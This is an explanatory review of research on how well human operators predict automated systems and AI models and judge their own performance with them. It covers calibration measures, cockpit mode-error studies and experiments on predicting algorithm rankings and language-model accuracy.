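# How well people predict automation and judge their own performance with it

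## What are the two judgements, and how is their accuracy measured?

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots, smoke alarms, spam filters and language models that draft letters all fit this definition. The operator is the person who supervises such a system, uses it or takes its advice, and the aid is the system itself.

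Operators make two judgements about their work with an aid, often without putting either into words. One is a forecast of what the aid will do and whether it will be right. The other is a self-estimate of how good the operator's results are with the aid's help. Errors in both cause problems. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Human-factors researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

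### Four quantities

Suppose a bookkeeper has to sort 20 invoices into tax categories. A language model proposes a category for each, and she accepts or changes it. The model's proposals are right for 15 invoices, her final answers are right for 13, and she would have got 11 right on her own. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Patton (2023) notes in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that operators often do worse with an aid than the aid would alone, because they reject correct advice. Researchers could ask the bookkeeper about four different things.

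| Quantity | Question to the bookkeeper | What the answer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next action | What will the model propose for this invoice, and will it be right? | What the model then proposes |
| Forecast of reliability | How many of the twenty proposals will be right? | 15 |
| Self-estimate of joint performance | How many of your final answers are right? | 13 |
| Estimate of uplift | How many more are right than if you had worked alone? | 13 − 11 = 2 |

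She can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. If she knows from long use that the model gets three invoices in four right, her forecast of its reliability is perfect, but she may have no idea which invoices it will get wrong. She may also believe that she catches every error, and so estimate their joint result at 20. If researchers ask her "how well does the tool work for you?" and compare her answer with whichever figure they have, they can find her overconfident or underconfident depending on the figure.

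Uplift is the hardest of the four to judge, because half of the comparison never happened. The bookkeeper can see the list she made with the model, but nobody can see the list she would have made without it. Researchers therefore have to ask people to work both with and without the model, or compare a group that uses it with a group that doesn't. Estimates of time saved are hard to check for the same reason. Joint performance is easier to score. Fernandes and colleagues, for instance, asked people how many law-school admission questions they had answered correctly with a chatbot's help, and those estimates can be checked against an answer key.

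It also matters when people are asked for an estimate. Before she starts, the bookkeeper has to guess how hard the invoices are, how well the model will handle them and how well she will spot its mistakes. Afterwards she has seen all twenty and can go by how the work felt, but she still does not know the score unless someone marks the list. The first estimate can help her decide whether to use the aid, and the second can help her decide whether to check the results and whether to use the aid again. Researchers who ask only afterwards have trouble telling whether a good opinion of an aid led people to use it or came from using it.

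### Bias, absolute error, calibration and sensitivity

Write *e* for an estimate and *a* for the actual value. The error of one estimate is *e* − *a*. Over *n* estimates, the bias is the average signed error:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ)

A positive bias means overestimation. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so researchers also report the mean absolute error, which drops the signs:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |eᵢ − aᵢ|

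A group can look accurate when measured by average bias even if none of its members are. If one operator guesses four too many and another four too few, their average bias is 0, but their mean absolute error is 4.

Calibration is the agreement between judgement and actual value over many cases. Where operators state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, perfect calibration means that of all the answers they hold with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To put a number on the shortfall, one sorts the *N* answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size *nₖ*:

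calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |average confidence in group k − share right in group k|

None of these measures captures whether the operator can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That ability is sensitivity, and its usual measure is the AUC, short for the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It has a simpler reading. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie as half a point. With *R* right and *W* wrong answers:

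AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W)

An AUC of 1 means that the operator was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 is the level expected by chance. AUC does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so an operator who becomes ten points more confident in every answer keeps the same AUC. It cannot be calculated for someone who made no mistakes, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

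Two hypothetical operators illustrate how much these measures can differ. Each answered 20 questions with an aid, getting 13 right and 7 wrong.

Operator A believes 17 of 20 answers are right, but only 13 are, which is a bias of +4. Suppose A is 95% sure of ten answers, all of them right, and 75% sure of the other ten, of which only three are right. A's calibration error is then 0.25, which is poor. But A is more confident in the right answer in 70 of the 91 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and equally confident in both in the other 21, which gives an AUC of about 0.88.

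Operator B correctly believes that 13 answers are right. B is 65% sure of each answer, and 65% of them are right, so B's bias and calibration error are both zero. But all 91 pairs are ties, so the AUC is 0.5.

A and B now each have time to look up seven of the 20 answers, and we assume that a look-up always exposes an error and lets the operator correct it. B knows that seven answers are wrong but has no reason to suspect one more than another, so B picks seven at random and finds 7 × 7/20 errors on average, or about two and a half. A picks seven of the ten doubtful answers and finds an average of 7 × 7/10, or nearly five. To be certain of correcting all seven errors, A needs ten look-ups and B needs 20.

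A is not the better judge in every respect, though. A expects only three errors and may well stop after finding the third, while B knows to keep looking. Bias affects how much an operator checks, and sensitivity affects where they check, so a study that reports only bias does not show whether its participants could have found their own mistakes.

Lee and See apply a similar vocabulary to trust. They define calibration as the match between trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, so it is low if an aid goes from poor to excellent and the operator's trust barely changes. They add specificity, which is high when trust attaches to a particular function or mode of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, and low when it attaches to the whole system over a long period. The formulas are hard to apply to trust because it is usually measured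 as a rating, which has no natural unit in common with reliability. A trust rating of seven out of ten is neither correct nor incorrect for an aid that is right 70% of the time. Estimates in counts or percentages can be compared with reliability directly.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is whether the person then switches the aid on, follows it, checks it or overrules it. Lee and See link the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

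Self-confidence, the operator's belief in their ability to do the task by hand, also affects the choice. Lee and See cite a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and use more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The aid was no worse in the familiar city, but drivers there could navigate better on their own, or thought they could.

John Lee and Neville Moray developed this comparison in the early 1990s, in experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four of them. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could leave the work to these or do it by hand. Over several trials, the experimenters introduced faults, recorded how much the operators used each controller, and asked operators to rate their trust in the automation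 and their confidence in their own manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version, Pasteurizer II, in which operators set two pumps and a heater and tried to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning or recirculating it.

In the first experiment, Lee tracked trust through transient and continuous faults and found that their effects spread over several trials. Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered gradually after it passed. According to Lee and See's account of this research, when a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not always recover fully when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest one reason is that an operator who has taken over a pump by hand no longer sees how its controller would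 have performed, and so misses the evidence that would restore trust. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Gao and Lee express this inertia in a formula. Leaving out random noise, trust after trial *n* is a weighted average of the previous trust and the operator's current belief *B* about what the automation can do:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

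The weight *s* sets how quickly trust adjusts, and Gao and Lee take a value of 0.5 from earlier work on trust in a similar task. Suppose that trust is at 1.0 and a fault lowers the belief to 0.6 for one trial, after which the belief returns to 1.0. Trust drops to 0.8, then rises to 0.9 and 0.95 in the two trials after the automation returns to normal.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee's second experiment compared operators' trust in the automation with their self-confidence. A time-series model, which tracks how the ratings and the use of the controllers change from trial to trial, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the controllers, once Lee had added a term for each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when the reverse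 was true. The third experiment gave the same result with different faults. The operators' standing preferences also corresponded to their general attitudes to automation, so the added term probably did more than improve the model's fit. In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation that they did not trust.

In Gao and Lee's later model, the preference for automation is simply trust minus self-confidence:

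P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator switches to manual control only when *P* falls below a negative threshold, and returns to automatic control only when *P* rises above a positive one. These thresholds are included because people did not keep switching back and forth. In the Pasteurizer II experiment, the 24 participants spent either nearly all of a trial in automatic control or nearly none of it.

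The difference between trust and self-confidence is roughly the operator's estimate of uplift, because it compares what the operator expects from the aid with what he or she expects to manage without it. An operator can therefore judge the aid accurately and still make the wrong choice about using it. Suppose an automatic controller handles 90% of situations properly and the operator handles 80% by hand. An operator who knows the controller's figure exactly, but puts his or her own at 95%, will switch it off and do worse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants made this kind of error. They had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation, although the experimenters had modelled the automation on the participants' own behaviour and the two performed equally well.

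The variance figures describe how well the model reproduces operators' choices. They don't measure whether the choices were good or the ratings accurate. An operator whose trust and self-confidence are both badly wrong still fits the model well if they act on them consistently. The figures also reflect more than the two ratings. As Gao and Lee point out, use in the time-series model also depended on earlier use, and people who ran a controller automatically on the last trial tend to do so on the next for many reasons. Since using the automation lets operators watch it, use can raise trust as well as follow from it, and a good fit doesn't show which came first. The plant also offered a choice between automatic and manual control. In the bookkeeper's case, the bookkeeper and the model both work on every answer, so the person has to judge the joint result, which self-confidence in manual control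 does not measure.

Trust alone is a weak guide to who relies on automation. Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used an aid or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15 (0.13 in her discussion of the result), so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also call the average correlation across people quite low. Patton's list includes Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, which had 18 participants and correlations of −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17. In that sample, people who trusted the automation more used it slightly less, though the difference may be noise.

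This result is compatible with the 60.9% to 86.5% because the two measure different things. The correlation across people measures whether more trusting people use the automation more. The time-series model tracks the same people from trial to trial and includes their self-confidence, habits and personal leanings. Someone who rates every machine highly, and himself higher still, lowers the correlation but not the model's percentages. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing how much operators rely on an aid.

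Patton then tested the comparison with 155 undergraduates, a larger sample than in the early studies, though she later excluded five of them. Participants had to dispatch trucks on one half of a screen, each within three seconds of its filling up, and match package codes on the other half. An aid flagged the full trucks but made errors on two trucks in fifteen. After working with and without the aid, participants chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice twice, once with easy codes and once with hard ones. Self-confidence exceeded trust by far the most among those who never used the aid, by less among those who used it once, and by the least among those who used it both times. This agrees with Lee's result. However, Patton asked for the ratings after the choice to avoid influencing it, so some participants may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had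 just decided.

The same experiment also gives evidence on how well self-confidence tracks performance. With the harder codes, the share of trucks that participants dispatched in time fell from 63% to 57%. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand fell only from 6.55 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. They were also no more inclined to switch on the aid.

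## How well do operators foresee what conventional automation will do?

Conventional automation, such as an autopilot or a pump controller, follows rules that its designers wrote. An operator who knew the rules and the current inputs could in principle predict every action, so this kind of automation should be the easiest to predict. Airline pilots should do particularly well, because they train on one type of aircraft and then fly it for hundreds of hours.

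### What pilots could predict

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined how pilots worked with the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a programmed route. The system has many modes. One holds a rate of climb that the pilot has set, and another follows a descent path that the system has calculated. Pilots select modes, but the system also changes mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves the permitted range. Short labels on the flight display show which modes are active.

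Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (15%). Of those who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Surprise was less common among pilots who had flown another computerised cockpit before (42%, against 72% of those who had not). Pilots with problems to report may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. The pilots' accounts are more informative than these percentages. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the aircraft would do. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

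The researchers then put 20 pilots through a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for the airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had almost finished training on it. An instructor acted as second pilot and air traffic controller. During quiet phases of the flight, the researchers asked, without stopping the simulation, what the system would do next or what it would do if something went wrong.

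Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about how the system behaves:

| What the pilots had to know or predict | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| The two main thrust labels that appear during the take-off run | 5 |
| The altitude below which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
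| All three ways of leaving the approach mode once it has locked on to the runway signals | 3 |
| How the system controls speed in a calculated-path descent | 9 |
| Where a calculated-path descent ends | 12 |

An error on the first item could be dangerous. Below 64 knots the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, drives the throttles towards take-off thrust. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Three of them realised this when the experimenters asked about it directly, and two were unsure and proposed to hold the throttles back by hand. Four pilots gave the right procedure, but one of them did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

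The question about approach mode revealed false beliefs as well as gaps in pilots' knowledge. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the mode, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six pilots wrongly expected that pressing the mode's button a second time would cancel it. An air traffic controller might order a pilot to leave this mode to avoid a collision, and the pilot would then have no time to try one button after another.

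Sarter and Woods chose the events because other pilots had reported trouble with them, and most flights include none of them, so these figures don't show that pilots mispredict three-quarters of what an autopilot does. Some questions also tested memory for a number more than the ability to predict behaviour. Eight pilots knew that the go-around mode becomes available somewhere on the way down, and a pilot who knows that can manage without knowing that the altitude is 2,000 feet. But in the aborted take-off and approach mode cases, a pilot has to act on a prediction at once.

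The pilots also seem to have been unaware of many gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than the questionnaire had led them to expect, especially among pilots with experience on the line. One comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." The comparison is indirect, since answers to a general question about "modes and features" are hard to match to specific failures. Still, it suggests that operators' own reports are a poor measure of how well they understand a system.

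### From a mode change to a surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but has a different effect in the current mode. Researchers first described such errors in word processors, where nothing happens until the user presses a key. Cockpit automation can change mode on its own, so a crew can also get into trouble by doing nothing.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call it an automation surprise when the automated flight system acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew does not expect. The surprise begins when the crew believes the system will do something other than what it is set to do. According to Woods and Sarter, crews seldom discover this from the displays and usually discover it when the aircraft flies through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, or stays level when it should have started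 down. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

The crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990 followed this pattern. Sarter and Woods reconstruct it in their earlier report:

1. During the descent, the aircraft came within 200 feet of the target altitude that the crew had entered. The system therefore switched to the mode in which it captures a target altitude.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. In the capture phase, this action also activates a mode called open descent.
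3. In open descent the engines go to idle, and the system holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. Altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply.
4. The pilot probably did not realise that the aircraft was in the capture phase, had no reason to expect a mode change, and so missed the new label on the display.
5. With the engines at idle, the system could keep up the speed only by descending very steeply.
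6. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact. The engines could not deliver enough power in that time, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

The pilot's beliefs at steps 1 and 4 are inferred, but the sequence explains why a wrong forecast is so hard to correct in a cockpit. Pilots do not watch the mode labels continuously, because for most of a flight nothing changes. They look when they expect a change. A pilot who fails to foresee a mode change is therefore likely to miss it when it happens, and so not notice that the forecast was wrong.

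Most surprises end less badly. In one report from the questionnaire, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent. By the time the pilots had worked out the cause and started down, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

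Woods and Sarter say surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next. All three conditions were present at Bangalore, and none is limited to aviation or to the 1990s. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, still lists unexpected or hidden modes and incorrect mental models among the ways work with automation breaks down. He also discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the automation worked as its designers intended but received unreliable input. To predict what such a system will do, a pilot needs to know both its rules and its sensor readings, which may differ from actual conditions.

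### Prediction as the basis of trust

Bonnie Muir proposed in 1994 that operators' trust in a machine begins with being able to predict it. She adapted a theory of trust between partners in close relationships. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes the theory's three stages. The operator first finds that the machine acts consistently (predictability), then judges the machine as a whole (dependability), and finally expects it to cope also with situations for which the operator has no evidence yet (faith). For example, an operator would first notice that a pump delivers the same flow each time, then conclude that it is a good pump, and finally trust it with a load it has never handled.

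Muir and Moray tested this account in two experiments, published in 1996, with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant like Lee and Moray's. Operators rated their trust and the qualities of the plant's pump as they worked. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which is the reverse of the order in the account. A new operator may have little except faith to go on, because judging whether a machine is consistent takes repeated observation.

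Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 students, more than in the original, and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust through most of the training and afterwards, in this group and in a later group of engineering students. The ranking of three related ratings can easily change from one small sample to the next, so the stages of trust remain unsettled. Her participants also used the automatic mode more than Muir and Moray's had, perhaps because automation had become a familiar part of life in the decades between the studies.

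Muir and Moray's other findings do not depend on the order of the stages. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components, much as Lee and Moray found with their controllers. Operators used the automation they trusted and took over from the automation they distrusted. This link between trust and use was closer than the weak average correlation Patton calculated across studies.

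The operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. This saves effort if the trust is justified, but it means that those who most overestimate the automation are the least likely to see evidence that they are wrong.

In the pasteurisation experiments, operators rated how well they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, but the researchers did not have them make predictions and check the results. The faults in Jieun Lee's replication differed in how predictable they were. In some sessions the pump always delivered 10% more than the operator requested, which an operator can learn to allow for, and in others it deviated at random. Lee concluded that the occurrence and type of faults had relatively small effects on trust in this task. An operator's trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether that operator could predict what the pump would do.

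### Signallers and a system they had used for years

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 railway signallers in the United Kingdom, each with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting. Students running a simulated dairy, by contrast, have only a few hours to learn the system, and their mistakes have no serious consequences. Automatic Route Setting sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not announce the route it will set next, so signallers have to forecast what it will do. If they expect a bad decision, they have to step in beforehand by setting a route themselves or blocking the system from part of the track.

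The researchers observed signallers at eight workstations in four control centres, for 90 minutes at a time, and noted every five seconds what they were doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Individuals varied greatly, even at the same workstation and time of day, and the time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about the system, including "I understand how ARS works".

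Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most at the same workstations. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable, thought it gave clearer information about what it was going to do, and trusted it more overall. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought the system was, and they differed on only one of the statements about reliability. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work, contrary to what laboratory experiments had suggested.

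Part of this result has a simpler explanation. All the signallers agreed that the system performed well under normal conditions, and they broadly agreed that it performed badly during disruption. An opinion that everyone shares cannot explain why some signallers intervene more than others. In the pasteurisation plant, the experimenters varied the system's competence. Competence may be just as necessary on the railway, but its effect may go unnoticed because the system is always competent enough under normal conditions.

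The statistical evidence is also weak. The comparison of interventions was between groups of eight and five signallers. If the researchers tested all 19 statements for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, they made 57 comparisons. About three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and nine passed. One signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so observing someone for a single afternoon may put them in the wrong group. Unlike Muir and Moray, the researchers found no relation between trust and the amount of monitoring.

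No one checked whether the signallers' understanding was correct or whether their interventions helped the trains. Those who intervened most may have foreseen bad decisions by ARS that their colleagues missed. Experienced pilots overrated their own knowledge in the cockpit studies, so agreement with "I understand how ARS works" shows only that a signaller feels able to predict the system. That feeling appears to influence how often signallers intervene, whether or not it is accurate.

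### Estimates of reliability

An operator may know how often an aid is right without being able to say what it will do next. Many experiments have tested this with aids that classify images or raise alarms, where the experimenter sets the aid's reliability and can compare it with participants' estimates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* and report that people often underestimate the reliability of an aid that is good but imperfect.

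Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants in a simulated warehouse task an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told one group that the aid was 60% reliable, another 75% and a third 90%. The first two groups underestimated its reliability, even though the second had been told the correct figure and then used an aid that matched it. The third group's estimates were the closest, probably because the inflated figure offset a tendency to underestimate the aid.

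The usual explanation is a "perfect automation schema", an assumption that machines do not make mistakes. People who hold it notice each error because it violates their expectation, and they give it too much weight. In its strictest form this is all-or-none thinking, in which people see an aid as either working or broken, and a single error is enough for them to consider it broken. Two findings fit this explanation. In a simulated X-ray screening task by Pop and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, participants who expected much of automation responded more strongly to changes in its reliability. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed.

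But errors can weigh more heavily than successes even for someone with modest expectations. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä-Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, found that a wrong recommendation lowered trust by more than a right one raised it. Suppose, for illustration, that each error lowered trust by three points and each success raised it by one. An aid that was right three times out of four would gain no trust over the long run, because three successes would only offset one error. Trust is not the same as an estimate of reliability, but the example shows that unequal weights are enough to make people undervalue a useful aid, whatever they believed about machines beforehand. The perfect automation schema may explain the unequal weights, but the experiments on underestimation alone cannot establish that it does.

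People also err in the other direction. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes an experiment by Yang and Hölttä-Otto in which participants memorised images and then picked them out of a larger set with recommendations from an aid. They trusted highly reliable aids too little and highly unreliable ones too much. The perfect automation schema does not easily explain the excess trust in unreliable aids, because their frequent errors should violate the expectation of near-perfect performance.

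A better explanation may be that people's estimates of reliability vary less than the aids' actual reliability. If someone's estimate is always halfway between the true figure and 60%, they will estimate 75% for an aid that is right 90% of the time and 45% for one that is right 30% of the time. They will therefore underestimate good aids and overestimate bad ones. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust has low resolution. Most experiments on underestimation used fairly good aids, so they would mostly miss the overestimation of bad ones. This explanation needs a test in which the same people estimate, in percentages, the reliability of many aids, from very poor to nearly perfect.

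Experience with other machines can also lead people to overestimate an automated system. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people who played video games directed search teams with the help of an automated system. The gamers started out overconfident in the system unless the experimenters had first given them a negative impression of it. They took a long time to lose this overconfidence, and they performed worse even though they rated their trust in the system higher.

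How easily people learn an aid's reliability depends partly on whether they use one aid at a time or several mixed together. Zhang and colleagues gave 36 students an aid that suggested whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In their first experiment, each session had a single aid, which was right in either 82% or 50% of cases, and participants learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. In the second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. The aids' overall reliability then made less difference to performance, and it mattered more whether the particular suggestion was right. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to learn how reliable each aid was when the evidence about several aids was mixed together. Workers who deal with several alarms, or with one alarm that is good at some things and poor at others, are closer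 to the second situation.

### Do better estimates lead to better work?

Designers and trainers usually assume that operators with accurate views of an aid will use it better. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* with an aid whose reliability moved up or down between blocks of trials, through levels of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. They found no evidence that well-calibrated participants, who noticed these changes and adjusted their estimates of its reliability and their trust in it, performed the task better or caught more of the aid's errors.

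One reason may be the range of reliability. A participant who can get 70% of the answers right alone does better by accepting the aid's advice whether the aid is 80% or 95% reliable, so noticing the improvement does not change the best policy. The other, more general reason is that an accurate estimate of reliability does not give a participant the sensitivity needed to find the wrong recommendations.

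The result does not extend to less reliable aids, because Merritt and colleagues tested only aids above the threshold of about 70 to 75% reliability that Zhang and colleagues cite. Below that threshold, people can make more errors with an aid than without it. Calibration should matter most near the threshold. An operator who thinks a 60% reliable aid is 80% reliable may keep using a harmful aid, and one who thinks an 80% reliable aid is 60% reliable may switch off a useful one.

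## How well can people predict what an AI model will do?

Under some conditions, people predict complex AI systems well. This is surprising, because experienced pilots mispredicted their own autopilots, which follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas a language model's answers depend on billions of numbers set by training. Even the model's developers cannot work out from those numbers what it will answer.

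### Complicated algorithms that people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if it matches an idea they already have, however complicated the algorithm's computation. For example, most people could predict whether a language model would classify a social media post as political, without knowing anything about how the model works.

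According to the researchers' theory, people predict an algorithm accurately if three conditions hold, and fail if any one of them does not. First, the idea behind the algorithm must be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily when people see what the algorithm does. The number of likes is available because it appears on every post, but few people would think of counting commas. Second, the idea must be compact, so that people can hold it in mind as a single concept. Likes, views and reposts can merge into "engagement", but likes, toxicity and recency remain three separate things. Third, the algorithm must be aligned, meaning that it applies the idea as the person would. A ranking by humour fails this condition for anyone whose sense of humour differs from that of the people who rated the training examples.

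To test this, Popowski and colleagues assigned each of 1,250 participants to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Participants first saw a feed with the algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and its lowest-ranked at the bottom, but no description of how the algorithm worked. They then practised on pairs of new posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. Finally, they made the same kind of prediction without feedback. Random guesses would be right about 50% of the time.

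| What the algorithm puts first | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None |
| The best-written posts, as scored by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Posts in which commas make up most of the punctuation | Available |
| The best-written or the worst-written posts, depending on whether a post has more than the median number of likes | Compact |
| Posts with the most likes, after random changes to the counts | Aligned |

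Participants predicted 85% of rankings correctly for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other twenty. The lowest figure among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other twenty was 61.6%. Simple computation was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict a ranking. They could predict one based on GPT-4o's opinion of the writing, but not one based on the number of commas, which a few lines of code could produce. The algorithm that reverses its order at the median number of likes resembles a cockpit system with two modes, and people did poorly with it too.

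Participants also described in writing how they thought the algorithm worked, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the actual rule. Participants whose description matched completely predicted 97.5% of rankings correctly, those with a close match 90%, and those with an entirely wrong idea 55% on average. Participants therefore had more trouble working out the rule than applying it. Only 133 had a close or complete match, and 125 of them were working with the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Popowski and colleagues report this as 61% of the participants in those groups, although 125 out of about 250 would be closer to half. Among participants working with the other algorithms, the share was under 1%.

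Participants who did not find the rule usually relied on whatever was prominent. When likes, views and reposts did not affect the ranking, 44% believed that they did. More than fifty people said they started with one simple idea and added others when a practice question contradicted it. One ended up with a list of views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, with no rule for combining them. A list like this does not yield predictions, and it is hard to disprove because some combination will fit almost any ranking.

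People can also predict well for the wrong reason. One participant consistently put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, because length happened to correlate in this set of posts with the ratio of likes, retweets and views that the algorithm used. The participant would have no warning if a different set of posts lacked that correlation, so success over a limited period does not prove that someone understands a system.

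If a person and an algorithm apply the same idea in the same way, the person's predictions will be right almost by definition. One of the theory's conditions therefore comes close to assuming the result, which makes the theory less surprising. The experiment is more informative about the other two conditions, which concern whether people can find the idea. It used pairs of posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart, which made prediction easier than it would be in an ordinary feed.

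A more important limit for people who work with an aid is that predicting a model's behaviour differs from predicting its errors, as Popowski and colleagues point out. Someone who expects a model to sort invoices into the correct tax categories will predict most of its output, but will be wrong about each invoice it missorts. To foresee those errors, people also need an idea of where the model goes wrong, and Bansal and colleagues have argued that this is easier if the errors follow a simple rule.

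### What people infer from one answer about the next

Chatbot users have to form their ideas of what the model will do from the few answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how users do this. The researchers start from the premise that people choose which questions to give a model, so its performance in use depends partly on what people expect of it.

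Write *f* for a model, *x* for a question and *f(x)* for the model's answer. The function *t(x, f(x))* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark gives each question a fixed weight *p(x)*, and the model's score is

benchmark score = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

In use, the weights are the shares of questions that people choose to give the model. Vafa and colleagues write them as *h(x | f)*, because people choose differently for different models:

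performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The choice depends on a belief *b(x | f)*, the probability the person assigns to the model answering question *x* correctly. After seeing how the model answered another question *x′*, the person revises this belief to *b(x | x′, f)*. The researchers call the rule for this revision the human generalization function.

They illustrate the consequences with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. This combination would be very strange in a human student, because people learn single-variable calculus first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will therefore probably trust it with all three subjects.

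Suppose each of the three subjects has ten questions. On a benchmark of all thirty, the first model gets ten right and the second gets twenty. But the user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user gives the second model all thirty, and it gets ten wrong. The user therefore gets a higher error rate from the better model, one in three, than from the worse model, which makes no errors. Whether the user is worse off with the better model depends on the stakes. Its ten additional right answers may outweigh the ten wrong ones for quiz questions, but for drug doses the wrong answers may do far more harm than the right ones do good.

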